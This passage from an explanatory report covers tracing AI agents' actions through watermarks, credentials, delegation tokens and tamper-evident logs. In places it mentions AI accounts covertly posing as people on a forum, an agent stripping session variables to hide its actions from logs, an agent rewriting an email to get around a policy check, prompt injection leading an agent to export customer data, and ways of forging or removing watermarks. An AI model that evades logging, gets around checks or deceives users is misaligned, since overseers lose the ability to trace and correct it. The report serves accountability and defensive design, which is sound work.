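The forum's moderators found out because the researchers messaged them. Ho (2025) reports that the message was "part of a disclosure step" in the study. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers used it to apologise for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but defended the work as important. The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics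 concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

The accounts may still have been detectable. Moderators are volunteers who see much less than Reddit does, and Reddit's staff may have noticed some of the accounts from private data. But the campaign lacked many of the usual public signs of a shared operator. Its purpose was to persuade individual posters, so the accounts didn't need to agree with or vote for one another, or join the same discussions. Their invented life stories also gave them different subjects and voices.

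The accounts also posted fairly infrequently. If there were 40, they averaged about 42 comments each over four months, or roughly one every three days. That is an ordinary pace for a person and leaves little text to compare. A moderator might have recognised some comments as AI-written, but would still have had to work out which came from the same team and which from other members using the same chatbot.

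### Why searching every pair produces false links

False links multiply quickly when an investigator compares every pair of accounts on a platform, because *n* accounts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A site with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs.

Suppose 1,000 of those pairs share an operator. A test that detects 90% of them finds 900. If it also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other pairs, it produces about 50,000 false links. Only 1.8% of the roughly 50,900 flagged pairs then share an operator. The table shows how much this percentage depends on the false-positive rate.

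| False-positive rate | False links | Share of flagged pairs that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 0.001% | about 500 | 64% |
| 0.0001% | about 50 | 95% |

Joining linked accounts into groups makes the errors worse. Among 10,000 accounts, a false-link rate of 0.1% per pair gives each account an average of ten false links. If those links fall at random, nearly all the accounts will end up in one group and appear to be run by a single operator.

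The number of pairs is also a poor guide to the number of operators. If the 1,000 true pairs came from 1,000 people with two accounts each, a test that misses 10% of pairs would miss 100 of those people. But one operator with 45 accounts produces 990 pairs. Missing a tenth of those would hardly matter, because the remaining links would almost certainly still connect all 45 accounts.

Wikipedia largely avoids this problem by testing only accounts that someone already has reason to suspect. In Solorio and colleagues' collection, administrators had confirmed 305 of the 410 cases, or 74%. If the same test, with 90% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, were used on such cases, more than 99.9% of its matches would be correct. The real figure would be lower, because people get accused when their accounts look alike, and those are the innocent pairs that a test is most likely to match wrongly.

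Another remedy is to require two kinds of evidence. If style and timing each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, only one unrelated pair in a million would match on both. A search of the 10,000 accounts would then produce about 50 false links and 810 true ones, so 94% of the flagged pairs would share an operator.

Among AI agents, though, those errors are often not independent. If two strangers install OpenClaw with the same model and keep its default schedule, their agents may match in both style and timing. A shared email address or payment method would be a better second piece of evidence, because the software doesn't supply either by default, but usually only the platform can see them.

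## Watermarks that identify the agent

A watermark is a statistical signal that a vendor or operator adds to an agent's output during generation and that someone with a secret key can detect later. Two copies of one model with the same prompt and schedule will share style and timing, because these are by-products of how an agent runs. A watermark can distinguish the copies because each copy's key changes its output probabilities differently.

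### How a keyed watermark works

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which software converts into a probability. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to mark text by altering these scores:

1. The software combines the secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to start a random number generator.
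2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the logit of every green token, then picks a token in the usual way.

The lists change from one token to the next, so a reader sees no steady preference for particular words. Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in unmarked text are green by chance, and marked text contains more.

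An unmarked text of 400 tokens would contain about 200 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 240 green tokens is 4 standard deviations above that, a z-score of 4. Unmarked text scores higher than 4 about 3 times in 100,000.

The mark is strongest where several next tokens are plausible. Suppose the software adds 2 to each green logit, which multiplies a green token's odds relative to a red one by about 7.4. If "boat" and "ferry" are equally likely and only "boat" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red token has a probability of 99.9%, the mark can lower it only to 99.3%. Detecting the mark therefore takes more tokens when the text is predictable. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) adapts the method to computer code, where many tokens are predictable, by testing only the tokens with several plausible alternatives.

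With a single key, the test shows only whether a text carries the mark. If every agent has its own key, an auditor can test a text with each key and attribute it to the agent whose key scores highest. The evidence accumulates quickly because a text with 60% green tokens, as in the example, differs from unmarked text by about 0.02 nats per token, twenty times the 0.001 nats between the two similar prompts that were so hard to tell apart.

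### Implicit Execution Tracing

Nian and colleagues built a method of this kind for texts that several agents wrote together. Implicit Execution Tracing works out which agent wrote each passage from the final text and a registry of the agents' keys:

1. Each agent receives an identifier, which serves as its key. At every token, software uses the key and the previous token to put the vocabulary in a shuffled order.
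2. The software raises some logits and lowers others slightly, following a wave across the shuffled order. The model then picks a token from the altered probabilities.
3. The auditor later rebuilds the shuffled orders for every registered agent. A token scores positively for an agent if that agent's mark would have made it more likely, and negatively if the mark would have made it less likely.
4. The auditor averages each agent's scores over a window of 64 tokens, moves the window along by 16 tokens, and repeats this to the end of the text.
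5. For each window, the auditor subtracts the second-highest average from the highest to get the leading agent's margin. A running total then tracks how far the margins are above or below their own average. The auditor places a boundary where this total is furthest from zero, provided it passes a set threshold, and then searches the rest of the text in the same way.
6. The auditor labels each segment between boundaries with the agent whose key dominates it.

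Suppose the ferry company's orchestrator writes 300 tokens and then pastes in 200 from a subagent. The orchestrator's key scores highest in the early windows. Its lead shrinks in windows that contain both agents' text, and then the subagent's key scores highest. The method finds the handover because the running total changes direction around that point.

The window has to be long enough to average out random variation but short enough to fit inside one agent's passage. With four agents in a chain, a 64-token window gave the best accuracy, 86%. Accuracy was 81% with 16 tokens, 84% with 128, and 77% and 64% in two runs with 256.

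Nian and colleagues compared their method with two earlier watermarks, the green-list method and Unigram, giving each agent its own key in every case. Unigram differs from the green-list method in keeping the same green list throughout a text, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains. The table shows the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent, with ranges covering the three ways of passing messages.

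| Method | Four agents | Five agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 86–87% | 83–85% | 82–83% |
| Changing green list | 82–83% | 79–80% | 79–81% |
| Unigram | 83–84% | 76–78% | 74–76% |

All the agents ran on the same small model, so these results show that keys can separate copies. However, Implicit Execution Tracing beat the best method without a watermark, which had a prototype of each agent's writing, by only 5 to 12 points. It had a clearer advantage in recovering the order of the agents' contributions, scoring 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 to 0.62 for the changing green list. The order in the finished text may not match who gave instructions to whom. The recovered labels also helped to find the agent responsible for a failure in transcripts without names.

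The mark had little measurable effect on accuracy. Nian and colleagues gave marked and unmarked agents 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems, in arrangements ranging from one agent to a three-agent debate. Every 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy included zero, but with only 100 problems in each set, the test could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points. A stronger mark made attribution more accurate, but the researchers chose a moderate strength to protect ordinary performance.

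### The cost of many keys

Each additional key raises the chance that an unmarked text will match one by accident. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, an auditor with 100 keys must limit each key's rate to 1 in 10,000, which requires a z-score of about 3.7. With a million keys, the required z-score is about 5.6.

The stronger the mark, the less text this takes. If each token adds 0.2 standard deviations, as in the example with 60% green tokens, the expected score after *n* tokens is 0.2√*n*, so it reaches a threshold *z* after (*z*/0.2)² tokens.

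| Keys in the registry | False-alarm rate allowed per key | Score needed | Tokens until the expected score reaches it | Tokens to detect 95% of marked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 140 | 390 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 350 | 720 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.8 | 560 | 1,020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 790 | 1,320 |

The last column is the more useful guide, because half of all marked texts fall short when the expected score equals the threshold. Going from 100 keys to a million only roughly doubles the text required, because high scores become so much rarer by chance as the threshold rises that a small increase offsets a huge number of extra keys. Weakening the mark has a larger effect, since halving the signal per token quadruples the text required.

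Short posts are hard to attribute even with few keys. The Moltbook texts that Goyal and colleagues studied averaged roughly 125 tokens, which gives an expected score of 2.2. An auditor could pool several posts from one account, but only by assuming that one agent wrote them all, which may be what is in dispute. Checking many texts also raises the threshold. A platform that tests 1,000 posts against 100 keys runs 100,000 tests, and would need a score of about 5.2 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%.

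*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends measuring how false alarms change as the number of users or keys grows. Nian and colleagues ran a small, related test by adding keys to the registry for agents that had written nothing. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points when the registry grew from 4 keys to 12, and by 0.2 when it grew from 6 to 14. But the true author's key was always in the registry, so the test doesn't show how often the method would attribute an outsider's text to a registered agent.

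### Why actions are harder to mark than prose

An agent's actions leave far fewer tokens to examine for a watermark than its prose does. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag '#TravelInspiration'", which software turns into two commands, one to bookmark and one to tag. The log keeps the commands but loses most of the wording that carried the watermark. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed outsiders only the final actions.

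A log may also contain few decisions. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.4 usable decisions per task on ToolBench, which tests how agents choose online tools, and 23 to 25 steps per task on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

Many of those steps allow only one sensible choice. The ferry company's agent has to open the timetable before it posts tomorrow's sailings, whichever watermark key it holds. A watermark that pushed it towards another action would make the log easier to recognise but could make the task fail.

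### Watermarks on behaviour

*Agent Guide* was the first method to mark an agent's choices instead of its words. In a simulated social network, agents could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. The model gave each option a probability, and the method raised the probabilities of three options, selected using a key and the round number. A detector with the key counted how often the agent chose one of the three options favoured in that round.

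Over 50 rounds, marked agents chose a favoured option 39 to 42 times, compared with 25 expected by chance. Their average z-scores were between 4.24 and 4.67 across six user profiles. Unmarked agents scored below the detection threshold of 2 in all 12 runs, but that is too few runs to establish a low false-alarm rate. All the marked agents used the same key, so the test did not show whether the watermark can tell agents apart.

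An and colleagues could not reproduce this success. On three benchmarks and three small models, Agent Guide's scores ranged from −2.17 to 1.83, all below 2. This may be because the original result depended on a strong bias toward the favoured options. If an agent would otherwise split its choices evenly, those options must become about four times as likely as the others for the agent to choose them in 40 of 50 rounds.

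Agent Guide also depends on the round number, so a single missing log entry shifts every later action to the wrong list. An and colleagues' own method, SeqWM, instead chooses the favoured options from the previous three actions, so a missing entry disrupts comparisons for at most four steps. SeqWM scored between 2.53 and 11.44 on the same benchmarks.

To judge these scores, An and colleagues rescored each log with 1,000 random keys and counted how many scored at least as high as the real one. This test doesn't assume that an agent's actions are independent of one another. With 1,000 keys, though, it can't establish a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 1,000. A registry of 100 agents needs a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take about 10,000 random keys.

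TRACE, from July 2026, marks an agent's choices without changing how often it takes each action across many decisions. For each available action, the key and the previous step's log entries determine a random-looking number *r* between 0 and 1. If the agent gives the action a probability *p*, the software calculates *r*^(1/*p*) and picks the action with the highest result. The chosen actions tend to have high values of *r*, which a detector with the key can check.

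The detector gives each choice a score of −ln(1 − *r*), which averages 1 in an unmarked log. In a marked log, the average is 1.5 if the agent had two equally likely options. If it had only one option, the average stays at 1, so the step provides no evidence. Gao and colleagues proved that the increase is at least half the entropy of the choice, a measure of how uncertain it was.

TRACE also uses the number of log entries as a second signal. The key and a step's position determine whether one or two entries follow the action, and any extra entry only repeats information the agent already has. An unmarked log matches this pattern at about half the steps, so the probability that it matches a given key at all 14 of 14 steps is below 1 in 10,000. That keeps the chance of a false match below 1% across a registry of 100 keys, and a registry of a million keys would need 27 steps to stay below the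 same limit. Rewording an entry doesn't change the count, and if some entries are lost, most of the evidence from the agent's choices remains.

A single ALFWorld log was usually enough to identify the marked agent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the choices identified it in 87% to 94% of cases and the entry counts in 85% to 86%. ToolBench logs were too short to use alone, but when the researchers pooled ten, the entry counts identified the agent every time. Gao and colleagues also report z-scores of 94 to 103 on ALFWorld, but these combine more than 130 tasks and don't measure how reliably one log identifies the agent.

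An agent marked with TRACE had a success rate within about one percentage point of the unmarked agent's, whereas a green-list method adapted to actions lowered the rate by 8.1 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks. TRACE also added 11 or 12 log entries per ALFWorld task. The experiment, like Agent Guide's, tested whether a log came from one provider's agent, not which of many agents produced it.

### Putting an identifier in the log

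A watermark can also encode an agent's identifier in binary, so the auditor doesn't have to try a separate key for every agent. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides the bits in an agent's choice of what to do next, again without changing how often it makes each choice. The software prompts the model to list its options with their probabilities, so an operator can use the method with a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

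Reading the identifier requires those probabilities, which ordinary logs may not keep. In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of AgentMark's identifiers when they had the original probabilities, but only 11.6% to 70.5% of the bits when they had to estimate the probabilities afterwards. Random guessing would get half the bits right, so they probably counted missing bits as errors in the lowest figures.

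Zhong and colleagues' own method, DASMark, marks the sentence the agent writes to explain each action, without changing the actions themselves. They trained a model to word these explanations in two slightly different ways. In each pair of explanations, the order of the two wordings represents a 0 or a 1. Across 12 combinations of task and agent software, the method recovered 94.8% of the bits on average, and task success was similar to that of unmarked agents.

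Without error correction, an auditor must read every bit correctly to identify the right agent. Successful tasks in the retail tests took about 13 steps, enough for six bits, or 64 identifiers. If errors are independent, all six bits will be correct about 73% of the time. Identifying one agent among a million takes 20 bits and 40 explanations, and all 20 bits would be correct only about 34% of the time. Extra bits for correcting errors would help but would need a longer log. The auditor must also be able to see the explanations, which many platforms hide.

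Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether whole identifiers could be recovered from agents' logs. Their method, AgentAnchor, marks actions with one of 256 possible owner numbers and returns no answer when the evidence is too weak. It identified the right owner from 42 of 50 single ALFWorld logs and from all 10 groups of five logs. In a simulated online shop, where the sequences of marked choices were shorter, it identified the right owner from 13 of 30 single logs and from all six groups. It never identified the wrong owner in these tests, which used unaltered logs.

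*MemMark* (2026) places a watermark in an agent's decisions about what to write, update, link and keep in long-term memory. This could help an investigator who recovers an agent's memory but not its posts or action logs. The tests covered only two memory systems and one benchmark.

### What the key belongs to

A watermark identifies an individual agent only if that agent has its own key. If every Claude conversation shared one key, the watermark would match both the ferry company's orchestrator and the hotel's agent. If the key were assigned to the fact-checker role, the watermark would match both the Claude and Qwen subagents at the ferry company. AgentAnchor's number identifies an owner, so it can show whose agent acted but not which of the owner's agents.

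Watermarks can tell instances apart only if each instance gets a new key when it starts. When the ferry company's orchestrator crashes at midnight, its replacement needs a different key, and the registry should record that both instances worked on the same job. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* advises keeping each key and the period when it was valid as part of the evidence.

Every agent must also use its key. The contractor can mark text from Qwen on its private server, but Claude's vendor would normally have to add a token watermark to Claude's output. Implicit Execution Tracing assumes that all agents cooperate. Unless the auditor sets a minimum score, the method will attribute text from an unmarked agent or a person to a registered agent. The watermark also has to be in place before the agent produces the text, because an audit cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured, as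 Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents*.

Ordinary editing weakens the watermark. When Nian and colleagues tested Implicit Execution Tracing with the true boundaries supplied, its token accuracy fell by 0.6% after they cut a quarter of the text, 2.4% after they translated it into French and back, and 5.3% after they did the same with Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6% when they replaced a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. Heavier rewriting weakens the watermark further, and someone determined to avoid attribution may be able to remove it entirely.

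When another watermarked agent rewrites a text, it can change which agent the watermark identifies as well as weaken the original mark. If a subagent invents a false sailing time and the orchestrator rewrites the report in its own words, the final text will carry the orchestrator's mark because the orchestrator generated the wording, even though the subagent made the mistake.

Anyone who copies an agent's key can produce the same mark, so the mark can point to the wrong agent. In AgentAnchor, the agents and the verifier share one secret, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has it can create evidence against any owner. Nian and colleagues used consecutive numbers starting at 42 as identifiers, which was adequate for a test, but a real system would need keys that nobody could guess.

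Even without the key, an imitator may learn enough from marked logs to produce a convincing fake. AgentAnchor guards against this by combining the key with a new public identifier for each session, so that patterns from old sessions don't carry over. Rahaman and colleagues created 50 counterfeit ALFWorld logs after studying 200 marked ones. The verifier attributed none of the counterfeits to the owner when they used new session identifiers, but it attributed 25 of the 50, and all 30 groups of five logs, when they used identifiers from sessions the imitator had seen. The mark's reliability therefore depends on a separate, accurate record of which sessions took place.

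## Identifiers, credentials and logs

Operators can avoid much of the work of tracing actions to agents by giving each agent its own identity before it starts. An identifier is a unique label for an agent. The agent proves that it may use the label by presenting a credential, such as a digitally signed token. A log is a service's record of each action and the credential used for it. An investigator can then look up which agent acted, as long as nobody has borrowed the credential or altered the log.

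### One request, logged two ways

Suppose Ines, a manager at the ferry company, tells the orchestrator that tomorrow's 08:15 sailing will leave at a different time. The orchestrator passes the job to its Claude subagent, which reads the harbour's notice and then calls a tool that edits the timetable database.

In the simplest arrangement, the contractor creates one login called ferry-bot and stores its key where all the agents can use it. Engineers call this a service account, because it belongs to software rather than to a person. The database then logs a line like this:

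```
09:14:07 account=ferry-bot action=edit_sailing old=08:15 new=08:30
```

Ines doesn't appear in the log line, which would be the same if the orchestrator, the Qwen subagent, the contractor or a stranger with a copy of the key had made the edit.

If the agents used Ines's login, the log would record her as the person who made the edit, even though an agent made it. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's access to a customer database. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at 2 a.m., the log records a legitimate employee making a permitted export. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that no later log can separate the agent's actions from the person's in such a case.

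The alternative is delegation, in which a token identifies both the person who gave permission and the agent using it. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password, has supported this since 2020 through an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693). It could work like this for the ferry company:

1. Ines signs in, and a login server issues a token with her name in a field called `sub`, for subject. The token permits timetable edits and expires after ten minutes.
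2. The orchestrator presents this token along with its own credential. The server issues a new token that keeps Ines under `sub` and adds the orchestrator under `act`, for actor.
3. The subagent makes the same exchange with its own credential. Its token lists the subagent as the current actor and the orchestrator as the previous one. The server also limits the permission to tomorrow's sailings.
4. The subagent sends its token with the edit. The database checks the server's signature, makes the change and logs the identities.

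```
09:14:07 sub=ines act=checker-3f9a via=orchestrator-81c2 action=edit_sailing old=08:15 new=08:30
```

An investigator can now see that checker-3f9a made the edit, that the orchestrator gave it the job, and that the permission came from Ines. The line doesn't show whether 08:30 was the harbour's time or the subagent's mistake. To find that out, the investigator would need the notice and the messages between the agents.

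According to Darinor, nobody enforces the delegation chain yet. Under RFC 8693, a service considers only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are included only for information, and a service may leave them out of its log.

### Credentials for short-lived agents

Delegation works only if the subagent has its own credential. A subagent may exist for just a few minutes, so nobody can register each one by hand. Workload identity automates registration. The platform that runs a workload, meaning a running program, checks facts the program can't choose for itself, such as which machine it is on, and then issues a credential that expires within minutes.

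Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells controls for agents, describe a system in which an agent proves its identity when it opens an encrypted connection. The system ignores any name in the message itself, because the agent could put any name there.

A workload may contain more than one agent, however. If the contractor's orchestrator and subagents all run inside one program, the platform may issue a single credential for all of them. To tell them apart, the contractor would then have to run each subagent separately or have the program assign identifiers that the platform can't check.

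### What an identifier refers to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance an identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number as well as a model name. The identifier has two parts, one for the AI system and one for the instance. It can link to information including the system's safety documentation, past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

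For this purpose, Chan and colleagues define an instance roughly as one user's chat session. They suggest what a vendor should do when sessions are copied, combined or changed:

| Event | Suggested identifier |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new chat | A new one |
| A user reloads a saved chat | The original one |
| A user regenerates a reply and continues both versions | A separate one for each version, linked to the original |
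| Software combines several instances into a new system | A new one, linked to those of its parts |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | A new system identifier, linked to the old one |

Rules like these let an investigator trace a copy's origin without deciding which copy is the "real" agent. They don't quite cover the ferry company's replacement orchestrator, which inherited notes but no conversation, though it could be given a new identifier linked to its predecessor's.

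The vendor will still miss some links between instances. This happens when a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat instead of reloading it, or uses private software to combine the answers of two instances. The vendor could search a user's chats for similar text, but Chan and colleagues consider such invasive measures appropriate only where the stakes are high.

Identifiers also need protection against attackers, who might alter one on its way to a website, forge one in the vendor's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. Preventing the reuse of a genuine identifier is harder, because the vendor has to tie it to each output or request. Without that link, an attacker's agent could send spam under another agent's identifier. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on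 identifiers alone.

Many existing schemes identify only the product. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can check they are genuine, but that signature alone doesn't distinguish one user's agent from another's.

### Recording the whole chain

An identifier in a log shows which agent made a call, but another agent may have decided on it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires each log entry to contain six items. The ferry company's edit might produce these:

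| Item | Ferry example |
|---|---|
| Chain of people and agents | Ines, orchestrator-81c2, checker-3f9a |
| Planner (the agent that chose the action) | orchestrator-81c2 |
| Executor (the agent that called the tool) | checker-3f9a |
| Tool | edit_sailing |
| Authority | Edit tomorrow's sailings |
| Rules checked, and the results | Sailing is not already under way: passed |

On a given job, a subagent can use only the permissions that everyone in the delegation chain shares. Suppose Ines may edit timetables and fares, the orchestrator may edit timetables and post on Moltbook, and the subagent may edit timetables and fares. The subagent can then edit only timetables. Without this limit, the orchestrator could get fares changed without having permission to change them, by asking the subagent to do it.

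Besanson arranges the entries as a tree, with each subagent's actions on a branch below the agent that started it. A chronological list would mix the two fact-checkers' actions. The tree also guards against what Besanson calls attribution dilution, where each entry identifies the agent one step back but nobody can follow a long chain back to the person who started it.

Besanson tested the design in 50 simulated runs of a purchasing system, each with 1,000 orders. A checking program found no gaps in the logs, and every action had a chain attached. These results show that software can produce complete records in the required format, but not that the identities in them would be correct if someone were trying to fake them.

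One safeguard is to have several parties keep records. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each log their own part of a job under a shared reference number. If the ferry company's subagent reports an edit that the database never received, the subagent's log won't match the database's.

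### Agent sessions in a cloud log

On 1 December 2026, Steele, in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrated a way to carry an agent's session identifier into the logs of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Coding agents often run on an engineer's laptop and use the engineer's access, so AWS can't normally tell the two apart. Steele's demonstration works in four steps:

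1. The agent starts a program that needs AWS. Claude Code, Codex and Amp, another coding agent, all pass a session or conversation identifier to the programs they start, in settings called environment variables.
2. Steele's tool reads those variables and asks an identity server for a token.
3. The server uses App Attest, a feature new to Macs in 2026, to verify that the request came from an unmodified copy of the tool. It then adds the user, the agent's name and the session identifier to the token.
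4. AWS copies these details into CloudTrail, its activity log. The AWS feature that does this had only recently launched.

Steele published a complete log entry from a test. Shortened, its main details were:

```
user=aidan  agent=amp  agent_session=T-01a23088...  agent_evidence=env
```

If a storage folder later disappears, an administrator can use the session identifier to find the conversation in which an agent deleted it. The last field records that the evidence that an agent was involved came from environment variables.

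App Attest protects the tool, but it can't guarantee that the variables are accurate. Steele notes that a malicious agent could remove the variables when starting a program and hide that it had started the program. The log would then attribute the action to the engineer alone. An entry without an agent's name is therefore weak evidence that a person acted. Steele intended the method for everyday operations rather than security. An AI wrote the demonstration code, and Steele had not reviewed it closely.

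Subagents may also be hard to distinguish from their parent agents. Programs normally inherit environment variables from the program that started them, so a subagent's actions could appear under its parent's session.

### How records mislead

The ferry company's orchestrator and its Claude subagent share one session in the logs of Claude's vendor, so the vendor also has trouble telling their actions apart. Each subagent needs its own identifier and a link to its parent.

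Credentials can also be leaked or stolen, and a bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. Moltbook's access keys worked this way, so strangers could post as any agent while the platform's database was exposed. A safer token works only with a private key that stays on the agent's machine and signs each request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz specify credentials of this kind for agents. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, although someone who takes over the machine still can.

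Even a perfectly protected credential doesn't show who influenced the agent. If someone uses a web page to trick the ferry company's subagent into posting a false time, the log will correctly identify the subagent and Ines, but the trick will be visible only in the text that the subagent read.

A delegation chain can also break when a job reaches a service that uses an older kind of login. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer commenting on the auditing proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie or an ordinary access key. If the tide website accepts only the contractor's key, its log will show that key but not Ines or the subagent. The contractor's software would have to record which subagent used the key and when.

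Logs often omit details that matter later, and a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many entries the log has. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues give an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether someone approved it or the agent got around the check.

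Records also need to outlast the agents. A subagent may exist for two minutes, while a passenger's complaint may arrive months later. If the operator has deleted the logs by then, nobody can use the identifier to find out what the subagent did. Chan and colleagues don't set a period for keeping records, but they note that banks already have to keep some records for fixed periods.

An agent's summary of its work is a poor substitute for a log. An orchestrator's report that "the agent corrected the timetable" omits which subagent made the edit and who authorised it. The report may also be wrong, because a model generated it. Besanson's design therefore requires the orchestrator to attach each subagent's original record, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz want services to log the requests they receive.

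### What a hash-chained log proves

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can alter past entries without leaving a trace. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this in four levels. The first is no protection. The second is an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not delete or reorder them. The third is a hash-chained log, which links its entries with cryptographic hashes. The fourth is a signed log, which adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

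A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing even one character of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find two sets of data that share one. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the previous code:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Suppose the timetable log has five entries and someone changes the third. The third code no longer matches its entry. Recalculating that code means recalculating the fourth and fifth codes too, so the final code changes. An auditor who wrote down the original final code will notice the change.

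Without that outside copy, the chain gives little protection against the log's owner. An ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second, so the owner could change an old entry and rebuild a chain of a million entries within seconds. Signatures stop outsiders from doing this, but not an owner who holds the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator of their own system with access to both the database and the key could rewrite the log, and that only someone with an earlier copy could tell.

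| What happened | Hash chain that only its owner holds | Signed chain, with the latest code also held by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited an old entry and left the later codes alone | Detectable | Detectable |
| The owner edited an old entry and rebuilt the chain | Not detectable | Detectable |
| The owner deleted the most recent entries | Not detectable | Detectable if the outsider's code covers them |
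| The software never logged an action | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| The software logged the wrong agent | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The last two rows matter most for attribution. If the contractor's agents all share the ferry-bot account, hash-chaining the log will preserve its entries, but the entries still won't show which agent acted.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose two further safeguards. A transparency log, which an independent organisation can run, issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or change what it contained. Remote attestation provides evidence of which software made the record and how it was configured, which makes it harder for a modified program to pass off invented entries as genuine. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also recommend keeping the recorder separate from the agent, because outsiders have little reason to trust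 an agent's record of itself.

Protecting logs doesn't have to slow agents much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and making a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a model usually takes to write a reply. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Where standards stand

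Policymakers and standards bodies increasingly want agents to have a traceable identity, meaning that others can find out which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents calls for tracking the behaviour of individual agents and establishing who is accountable for each. China's internet regulator wants a central register of agents, and a Chinese standards committee is developing separate identifiers for agent software and for its instances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, lists identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety measures depend on.

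The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonating their users. OAuth's token exchange already provides the basic mechanism for this, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is considering what else agents need. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings on this and related questions in September, with more to follow in October. The proposals were at different stages, and being discussed at these meetings did not make them standards.

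*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the groups responsible for OAuth and workload identity at the IETF's 127th meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2026. Participants discussed how OAuth has often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about a subagent, and warns that identifiers could let companies track the person behind it.

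The same meeting included an exploratory session on auditing agents, called AUDIT. The IETF had declined an earlier request for the session in July, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and allotted half an hour to discussing the scope and charter of a possible working group. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design is an individual draft from May and has no formal standing.

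The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at a similar stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked for comments on how to identify agents, control their access, audit them and prevent later denials of what they did. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and was planning a project to demonstrate workable methods. NIST has since published a summary of the comments.

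Standards will help only with agents whose operators follow them. A vendor can assign an identifier to every instance it hosts, but only the contractor can assign one to the Qwen subagent on the private server. Chan and colleagues suggest making this easy with an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. They also suggest that websites accept fewer requests from agents without identifiers, but not block them. Some operators will still prefer to stay anonymous, and investigators will have to trace their agents by other means.

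## Tracing an unknown agent back to an account

An investigator can sometimes trace an agent that has no identifier, because many capable agents run on a vendor's model and leave records with the vendor. The investigator still has to find the right records among everyone else's. An intrusion in July 2026 shows how hard this can be, even for two companies willing to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

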